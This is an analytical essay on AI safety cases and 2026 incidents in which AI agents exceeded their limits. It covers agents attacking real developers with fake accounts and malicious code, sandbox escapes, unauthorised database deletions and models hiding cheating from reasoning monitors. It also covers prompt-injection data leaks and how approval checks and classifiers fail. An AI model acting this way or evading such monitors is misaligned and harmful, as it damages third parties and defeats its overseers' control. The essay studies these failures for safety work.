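Low scores are good evidence only if the puzzles resemble real attacks and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a government's hackers might have private data that lets them train the model better than the evaluators could. They suggest outside validation as a check on the evaluators, and cautious thresholds to allow for the hackers' advantage.

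The template treats each claim as either true or false, so a claim counts as true once evidence supports it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would be surer of some claims than of others, and suggest that future work attach probabilities to the claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) presented the template as a proof of concept that covers only some of the relevant arguments. A full safety case might also have to argue, for example, that the developer has a good safety culture.

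### The expiry date

Clymer and colleagues limited the conclusion to a deployment window, the period for which a system operates in a stated setting. Extending that period requires a new assessment, much as companies in other industries must renew their certificates. The developer must also show that the system will stay incapable throughout the window, even if it learns from use or people modify it.

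"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates inability arguments "strong" for practicality and for how much confidence they can give, but "weak" for how well they apply to very powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that engineers in other safety-critical industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Goemans and colleagues similarly ask developers to watch for new kinds of attack, have a procedure for revising the safety case, and be able to take the model offline quickly. They concede that harm may occur before anyone can detect it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Nobody can effectively withdraw an openly released model.

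A model can become more dangerous after release without further training, because people build better software around it. A developer may also release a successor and assume that what evaluators correctly concluded about the old model still applies to the new one.

Parts of the 2024 template have expired. It covers people who use AI to attack someone, and describes threats from AI systems acting autonomously as "speculative at this stage". That was reasonable at the time, but within two years models had broken into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Even a correct assessment under the template of whether a model helps human attackers would have missed this danger, because no human attacker took part.

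A developer can estimate how long a margin will last. Suppose evaluators measure cyber ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of work for a human expert. If the model now handles tasks of $H_{\text{now}}$ hours, danger begins at $H_{\text{danger}}$ hours, and the length doubles every $D$ months, then the margin lasts about

$$t = D\times\log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{danger}}}{H_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

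months. AISI has reported a doubling time of about 4.7 months for autonomous cyber ability, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If a model handles tasks of two and a half hours and a serious attack takes 20, the margin is eightfold. That sounds comfortable, but it amounts to only three doublings, or about 14 months. If progress is twice as fast as the estimate, the margin lasts seven. And the estimate does change: gentic.news reports that AISI revised its doubling time twice in five months, and that two new models then exceeded its latest projection. A fixed date for the next test is therefore risky unless faster progress can bring it forward.

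The 20 hours comes from a real test. AISI estimated that a person would need about that long for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises how Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did on it. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and managed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. An inability argument that relied on those puzzles in early 2025 would have collapsed in little more than a year. (Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulation, and AISI is now building tests with active defences.)

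Evaluators also run out of tests that a model can fail. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy evaluations, meaning they scored too high for the tests to show their limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about what its models could do therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices on an open-ended research task, and it had a little extra information from Anthropic. The conclusion may well be right, but by then it rested more on expert judgement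 than on tests the model had failed.

### Why a sandbox claim is partly a claim about the model

Once a model has a dangerous skill, the developer needs a different argument, such as that control measures would stop the model from causing harm. Clymer and colleagues point out that this argument has much the same structure as the argument that the model cannot cause the harm. The developer again uses proxy tasks and a margin, now to show that the model cannot get past the controls. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues could write that GPT-4 appeared far from able to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

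A claim that a sandbox holds is also a claim about the models inside it. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model escaped a restricted sandbox in a spring 2026 test that had told it to try. Because it was following instructions, the test showed that it could escape, not that it was inclined to. But the failure of earlier models to escape was no longer much evidence that a similar sandbox would hold. A few months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI had tested.

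Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. After the summer's incidents, it also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but without compromising systems outside the sandbox. The search is good evidence about the models Anthropic had by summer 2026, but much weaker evidence about their successors.

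### An accepted risk that AISI did not revisit in time

No sandbox failed in AISI's July 2026 incident. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, so that they could download tools and show what a capable attacker might do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

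The behaviour varied widely across models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected Mythos 5 runs, and the remaining figures come from AISI.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

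Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models never did, so open internet access may have been reasonable for them, although zero in 44 runs is still compatible with a true rate of 6 or 7%. A single decision about internet access for all seven models was bound to be a poor choice for some of them.

AISI recognised that internet access could lead to harm, but it weighed that risk against the value of realistic tests and judged it acceptable for earlier generations of models. It now says that it did not revisit that judgement "quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. AISI had isolated the agents from its other internal systems, and no agent tried to break through that barrier, so none of them escaped from a sandbox.

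Still, the decision to accept the risk involved assumptions about the models. AISI expected agents to use the internet to fetch tools and did not anticipate that they would attack real people. It did not specifically tell them not to, because earlier models had not clearly needed that instruction. Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing classifiers. That is easier to say in hindsight, but without those two protections, little besides the models' own restraint could have prevented the attacks.

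In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had exceeded their limits after similar difficulties. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, since some agents exceeded their limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, so the alert came only from its general security monitoring. AISI says purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

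Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding live monitoring. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI faces a new version of the same decision with later models. In October, AISI and Anthropic both published further analyses of the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised when someone was testing them. If training is responsible, evaluators could reasonably give the newer models more freedom, but if the models recognise tests, their good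 behaviour is poor evidence of what they would do outside one.

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from its models. One section covers misalignment, the danger that a model might pursue harmful aims its developer did not intend. The section's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

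Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. It also says that the models' covert capabilities could be stronger than it believes, or that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this section for METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right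 to veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model has the ability to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail to stop it. The overall risk is

$$0.10\times0.01\times0.50=0.05\%.$$

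If a later model has a 50% chance of having the ability, the risk rises 50-fold, from 0.05% to 2.5%, even though neither the model's alignment nor the safeguards have got worse. Safeguards that failed only 1% of the time would bring the risk back down to 0.05%.

METR's conclusion therefore depends on the models' limited ability, and it applies to the models that Anthropic had in July 2026. Those models were already about three months old when the review appeared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little evidence for judging how long the conclusion will hold.

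METR also reviewed the August report's discussion of the automation of AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An argument that appears to be about alignment can also depend on a model's inability. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) is that the model cannot undermine Anthropic's alignment assessment. The report bases this partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. If a later model could undermine the assessment, good results would no longer show that it was well aligned. The developer would then lose both the claim of inability and some of the evidence for trusting the model without that claim.

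Safeguards need checking too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse. It made the second change because its classifiers had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. More capable models did not cause that gap, but they make such gaps more dangerous because the model behind a failed safeguard is less likely to be harmless.

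### Whether monitors can trust what a model writes

Developers trust chain-of-thought monitoring partly because they try not to train on the reasoning being monitored. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring program has access to the written reasoning, the model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its score. It could then keep misbehaving without giving its monitors any sign of it.

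OpenAI research from 2025 gives an idea of what a developer could lose. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of cases of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. When researchers penalised another model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it still cheated, though less, and no longer mentioned cheating there.

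Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring program see Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task.

In August, Anthropic wrote that "a fraction of runs" had trained on reasoning by accident. It blamed several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments, and while tracing them it found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. These discoveries contributed to its decision to freeze changes to those environments that spring. It has since added technical measures that make such accidents less likely. The August risk report also has a section on the subject. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz summarizes that section by writing that the reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

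It is hard to tell how much damage this did. OpenAI's researchers penalised the reasoning on purpose, whereas Anthropic's scoring program had access to the reasoning but may often have ignored it. Still, 8% of a large training run is many attempts. Reading the model's reasoning cannot settle the question, because a model that had learned to hide its intentions might write much the same things as one with nothing to hide.

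Some evidence suggests that models' reasoning was still informative in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents openly discussed their attacks in it, and Mythos 5 wrote down its doubts about publishing a malicious package before publishing it. Reasoning had never been a complete record, though. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which Naru News also describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answers to match hints hidden in the questions, but on average it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only one time in four.

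Monitoring can create the same pressure as scoring. If a monitor blocks certain actions during training, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the actions. When Anthropic added a live classifier to its riskier training environments after the July incidents, it modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

A new design can also weaken the monitoring, even if the developer never trains on the reasoning. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. The report alarmed some safety experts, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). If less of a model's thinking appears as text, a monitor that reads it has less to check, and a catch rate of 95%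 on an older model may not apply to the new one.

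## Tool misuse and data leaks in deployed agents

A deployed agent works on its customers' real mail, code and databases. Strangers can often write text that it reads, and usually nobody at the developer is watching.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and anything it reads while working all as text. It has learned to tell instructions from material it should only read, but nothing guarantees that it always will. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, file or email so that the agent takes it as an instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as an agent that abandons the user's task for the attacker's. The user may never see the planted text.

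An agent may leak private data if it can read that data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send data out. Many products combine all three, because an assistant that can't read or answer mail isn't much use. Removing any one of them should prevent the leak, since the agent would then have no secrets to leak, an attacker would have no way to instruct it, or the secrets would stay where they are. But "it cannot send anything out" is a claim that a failure is impossible, and OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access either.

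Current models resist most of these attacks. Anthropic hired a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models without extra safeguards, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 0.09% is not negligible if an attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

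$$1-(1-0.0009)^{1000}\approx 0.59,$$

and a real attacker would repeat whatever came closest to working.

### Rehberger's argument

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger decision to companies that sell AI agents. Rehberger argues that models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet vendors treat their output as dependable and let it trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers lower their guard or stop supervising the agents. They confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

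Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines. According to CraftedSignal (2026), nobody had reported a high-profile catastrophe of that kind at a large company as of May 2026. That may change, since Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection.

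Rehberger is right that a quiet period is poor evidence of security, particularly when victims may not notice a leak. He also makes the historical claim that quiet periods lead companies to relax. To support it, you would need cases in which a company loosened an existing protection after a period without known incidents.

### Leaks from office assistants

The best-known leaks reportedly involved flaws that were present when the products shipped, not the removal of protections that used to prevent them. EchoLeak, which researchers discovered in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An email that the user never opened could cause Copilot to send private files to an attacker. Hive Security gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as the first prompt injection shown to work on a production system without a click by the user.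 GeminiJack, which Noma Labs disclosed in December 2025, exposed mail, calendars and documents in Google's Gemini Enterprise, also without any action by the user. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* attributes it to a flaw in the product's architecture, which Google then patched.

It is also unclear whether anyone lost data. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which labels its entries automatically, classed nine of eleven news articles about GeminiJack as describing an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, and the other two as describing only a hazard. According to one of those two entries, Google fixed the flaw before any actual harm occurred. Counting such entries is therefore a bad way to estimate the number of real leaks.

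Together, these flaws fit Rehberger's argument better than any one of them does. Google patched three flaws in its Gemini products in September 2025, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks*. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that in April 2026, Capsule Security's researchers reported leaks through Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, and that both companies patched the flaws. In July, four research teams broke agents in four ways within ten days, all through what Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, considers the same underlying flaw. Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). In September, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI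 Agent Risk*, described new weaknesses in Agentforce that exposed customer records.

Vendors have kept selling products that combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. This looks a little like NASA's handling of the O-rings, except that the vendors fixed each flaw researchers reported. They may also have knowingly accepted some risk in exchange for a useful assistant. There is no documented case of a vendor relaxing its precautions after months without an incident, but companies rarely publish such decisions, so this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

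Agents can also leak data without an attacker. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents had placed more than 13,000 screenshots, some showing customer records or unreleased features, in public code repositories. A defence against planted instructions would not have prevented these leaks.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). The company then began automatically separating the databases that developers experiment on from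 the ones their customers use. The deletion would have been much less likely if Replit had done this earlier. Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him that restoring it would not work.

A 2026 case is better documented because both the customer and the supplier published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. On April 24, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment. In nine seconds, it deleted a storage volume to try to fix the problem, but the volume turned out to hold the live database.

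The agent had used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. When he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evaluations for it.

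Railway had a protection against accidental deletion, but it didn't cover the route the agent took. Customers who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through its programming interface took effect at once, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Scripts had long used that interface, and an engineer who writes a deletion into a script normally means it, but an agent may send the same command on a guess. The assumption that these deletions were deliberate became unsafe when agents began using the interface, even though Railway had not relaxed any safeguards after months without incident. Similarly, a limit that held on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5.

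Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane says that every token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the job needed. Either way, Crane was relying on a limit that nobody had set on the token.

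PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy of the database. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars for which the rental companies had no booking. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

Crane relies heavily on a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model will write a confession when asked, and it may not describe what caused the deletion. Replit's agent also wrote one, and was wrong about whether the data could be restored. The missing undo period is much firmer evidence because Railway confirms it.

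Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to its programming interface. Abdelwahab writes that the issue therefore "can't happen moving forward", which anyone can test by deleting a spare volume and trying to get it back. Abdelwahab also makes a much broader claim, that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" through Railway's special connection for AI tools because it offers only a fixed set of functions. That limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted function on the wrong thing.

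### Why people stop reading approval requests

An obvious protection against leaks and deletions is to make the agent ask before it acts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to request approval by default for every file it wrote and every command it ran. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%. The company calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to the requests.

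A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and only 3% of individual requests, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the request on the screen was replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue can explain that fall, but five out of six testers missed the danger even near the start, so many of them probably never read the requests or did not understand them. (The testers were working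 on a practice system, and people might take more care with their own.)

Many users also switch approval requests off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests bypassed.

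This is the clearest published example of the loosening that Rehberger describes, though here users are doing the loosening, and the figures don't show why. According to Anthropic, "permission fatigue" was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing the checks. People who are tired of permission requests may still believe that something can go wrong, but the effect on the protection is the same.

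### Fewer requests, chosen better

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, introduced in March 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Most routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead unchecked. A classifier examines the rest and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

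The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reasons about each action the filter flags. In the March tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is about nine of only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

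Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. This avoids the weakness of the offline monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning about a simulation.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The two checks were not independent, since testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught but only 5% of the 116 it missed.

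These results support replacing a stream of requests with a classifier. They give weaker support to the idea that people read carefully when an agent asks them less often, because Anthropic did not test that directly. Fewer requests might restore the testers' early catch rate, but that was only 17%, so the requests would also have to improve, for example by showing a whole plan and its consequences instead of one command.

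Some of Anthropic's other evidence is less informative than it looks. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have based that choice on the work they were doing. Anthropic also reports that none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The success rate without safeguards was 0.09%, which would give less than one success in 720 attempts on average, so that result is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

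Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since auto mode lets its agents work for longer. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it conceded in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action.

Amazon tightened its safeguards after a cost-reporting service went down in one of its 39 cloud regions in December 2025, while an engineer was using its coding agent, Kiro. According to the AI Incident Database, an engineer's change to a live system would typically need a colleague's approval, but Kiro's changes did not. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon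 then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. According to SoftwareSeni's *Amazon's Internal Probe*, Steve Tarcza, an Amazon director, went further and said that a human must approve every change an AI makes, even publishing a document.

That rule may work well if an agent makes a few changes a day, and a colleague who has to answer for a change may read it more carefully than a user waiting for a task to finish. If the agent makes hundreds, the rule recreates the conditions under which Anthropic's testers approved nearly everything. An undo period like Railway's depends less on anyone's attention, because it still helps after a person and a classifier have both missed a deletion. It doesn't help with a leak, because nobody can take back data that has already gone out.

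## Whether belief in impossibility caused the gaps

Nearly every accident surprises somebody, so an investigator can nearly always find a false assumption, whether or not it caused anything. To blame a missing monitor on a belief that the failure was impossible, you need evidence that people held the belief beforehand and that they would otherwise have built or kept the monitor.

Two of the older cases nearly meet this standard. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 fault tree and replaced hardware interlocks with software. Ariane's engineers reasoned that three variables were safe to leave unprotected. No AI company appears to have published a comparable document from before its 2026 incidents.

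### What the 2026 cases document

The reasons in the last column come from the organisations themselves, mostly after something had gone wrong.

| Case and assumption | Measure missing or ignored | Form of decay | Reason the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular: the machines were offline | A check of the network; live monitoring | Never built | It relied largely on one layer of defence |
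| OpenAI's and Meta's tests at Irregular: the machines were offline | Not published | Unclear | A misconfiguration (OpenAI); its testing partner's error (Meta) |
| OpenAI's July tests: the package service only fetched software | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Never built for these tests | Monitoring had focused on staff who used models to write code |
| OpenAI in May and June: not published | A team's sighting of agents online; an alert | Alarm not acted on | Staff did not yet understand the implications (May); none (June) |
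| AISI's tests: agents would use the internet to fetch tools | Rules on internet use; live monitoring | Not revisited | It did not review an accepted risk quickly enough |
| Anthropic's training environments: the flagged ones were sound | Automated flags | Alarm dismissed | Reviewers took the flags for false positives |
| Cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI: other barriers, or the model's restraint, would prevent harm | Classifiers | Removed | To measure the models' full ability |
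| Railway: a program that deletes data means to | An undo period | Not revisited | Engineers who script a deletion normally intend it |
| Claude Code users: not known | Approval requests | Removed by users | Permission fatigue, according to Anthropic |

Google has published too little about its own test at Irregular to fill a row.

Nobody in the table says they reduced monitoring because they thought the failure impossible. People removed a measure in two of the nine rows, once to get accurate scores and once, apparently, because they were tired of clicking. In four rows, counting AISI's live monitoring and Railway's undo period, the measure had never existed where it was needed. Evidence for the central claim therefore has to come from measures that nobody built, which leave the fewest records.

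Anthropic's offline tests best fit the claim that belief in impossibility caused the gaps. Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was no internet access, and it had no process for checking this. But it describes evaluations as something its spring security work "missed", which suggests that nobody considered a monitor and rejected it. A team that has never thought about a failure acts as if the failure were impossible without having any belief about it.

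Belief in impossibility explains OpenAI's gaps less well. OpenAI lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks its network controls were meant to address, so the designers evidently thought that agents might get online. It also had a monitoring tool, which raised alerts. The designers seem to have overlooked one way for agents to get online, and staff then underestimated the seriousness of what they saw.

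AISI knew that its agents were online and still had no live monitoring designed for the test. This suggests that belief in a closed network wasn't the main reason monitors were missing, since you would otherwise expect people who ran open tests to watch them more closely. The speed of discovery is inconclusive, because AISI noticed its problem within days, but Anthropic's visa applications, which also came from online tests, went unreported for months.

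### Skipped security basics

A simpler explanation is that these organisations neglected ordinary security. One basic rule, least privilege, is to give each user or program only the access it needs. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to its package service, which was enough for them to start leaving one another messages. Anthropic had no routine for confirming that a sandbox was sealed. This explanation of the two lapses doesn't require anyone to have held a view about what AI agents could do.

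OpenAI partly accepts this diagnosis. It writes that "core security fundamentals", including least privilege and strong authentication, remain as vital as ever, and it now puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. But better basic security might not have been enough, since agents got back online after OpenAI removed the shared login.

The neglect was also uneven. In the months before its incidents came to light, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, so it was not careless about everything. The published accounts fit two explanations. Staff may have skipped checks where they saw no danger, in which case the belief caused the neglect. Or they may have started with the systems whose loss would do the most harm and not reached evaluations yet.

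### Safeguards removed to measure ability

Evaluators switched off the classifiers on purpose and gave their reasons, which fully explains the classifiers' absence. The missing production safeguards could make a large difference. In an evaluation OpenAI created after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

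But the wish for accurate scores doesn't explain why nobody was watching. OpenAI already offered customers auto-review, a system in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead. OpenAI later tried auto-review on runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company could have set it to alert staff without blocking anything.

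This also limits how far a lack of technology can explain the gap. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. That may be true of a model that hides its intentions, but in July the company already had a detector that probably would have worked, and nobody had connected it to the tests.

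Deliberate removal is compatible with the central claim. Evaluators remove a classifier to get a measurement, but they consider this safe because they expect the containment to hold. AISI is an exception, since it removed classifiers while the internet was open, having judged the risk acceptable.

### Work that outran its reviewers

Overload explains ignored alarms better than belief in impossibility does. The best-documented example is Anthropic's training environments. Anthropic began building tools to catch unwanted behaviour in training after it was late to notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat. By spring 2026, an automated system reviewed every environment before and during training. A person still had to judge each flag, and problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives.

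Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers dismissed, or why. But its staff can hardly have thought that flawed environments were impossible, because in February they had thrown away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. A reviewer with a long queue and many false alarms can let a bad environment through while knowing that bad ones exist. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise, both sensible remedies for overload.

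The dismissed flags concerned training, so they don't explain why nobody noticed the open connection in the tests at Irregular. They might help explain what the models did with it. Anthropic trained an experimental model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to its real incidents. The experiment makes this plausible, but environments that allowed cheating were much more common in it than in ordinary training. Anthropic flagged only a fraction of the ordinary environments, and not all of those allowed cheating.

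OpenAI may have had a similar problem with pace. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This suggests OpenAI saw its speed as part of the problem, though a company under investigation also has reason to look cautious.

Time pressure is the most direct alternative to the claim that belief in impossibility caused the gaps, because a team with no time may leave out a monitor even if it believes the failure is possible. Both causes can also contribute to the same gap, since a rushed team has to skip something and will probably skip the check that looks pointless.

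### Misaligned models

An open internet connection does no harm unless a model uses it, and AISI's results are the best evidence for putting the main blame on the models. In a test where every model had open internet access and no monitor, Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, while five other models never did. Anthropic now blames its own incidents partly on two alignment problems: its models explained away signs that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

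People who hold this view expect containment to fail sometimes, even when everyone is careful. A company that runs millions of tasks will set some that nobody can solve and will leave some connection open, so it needs models that stop when something is wrong. Ajeya Cotra's warning against relying only on secure test environments fits this view.

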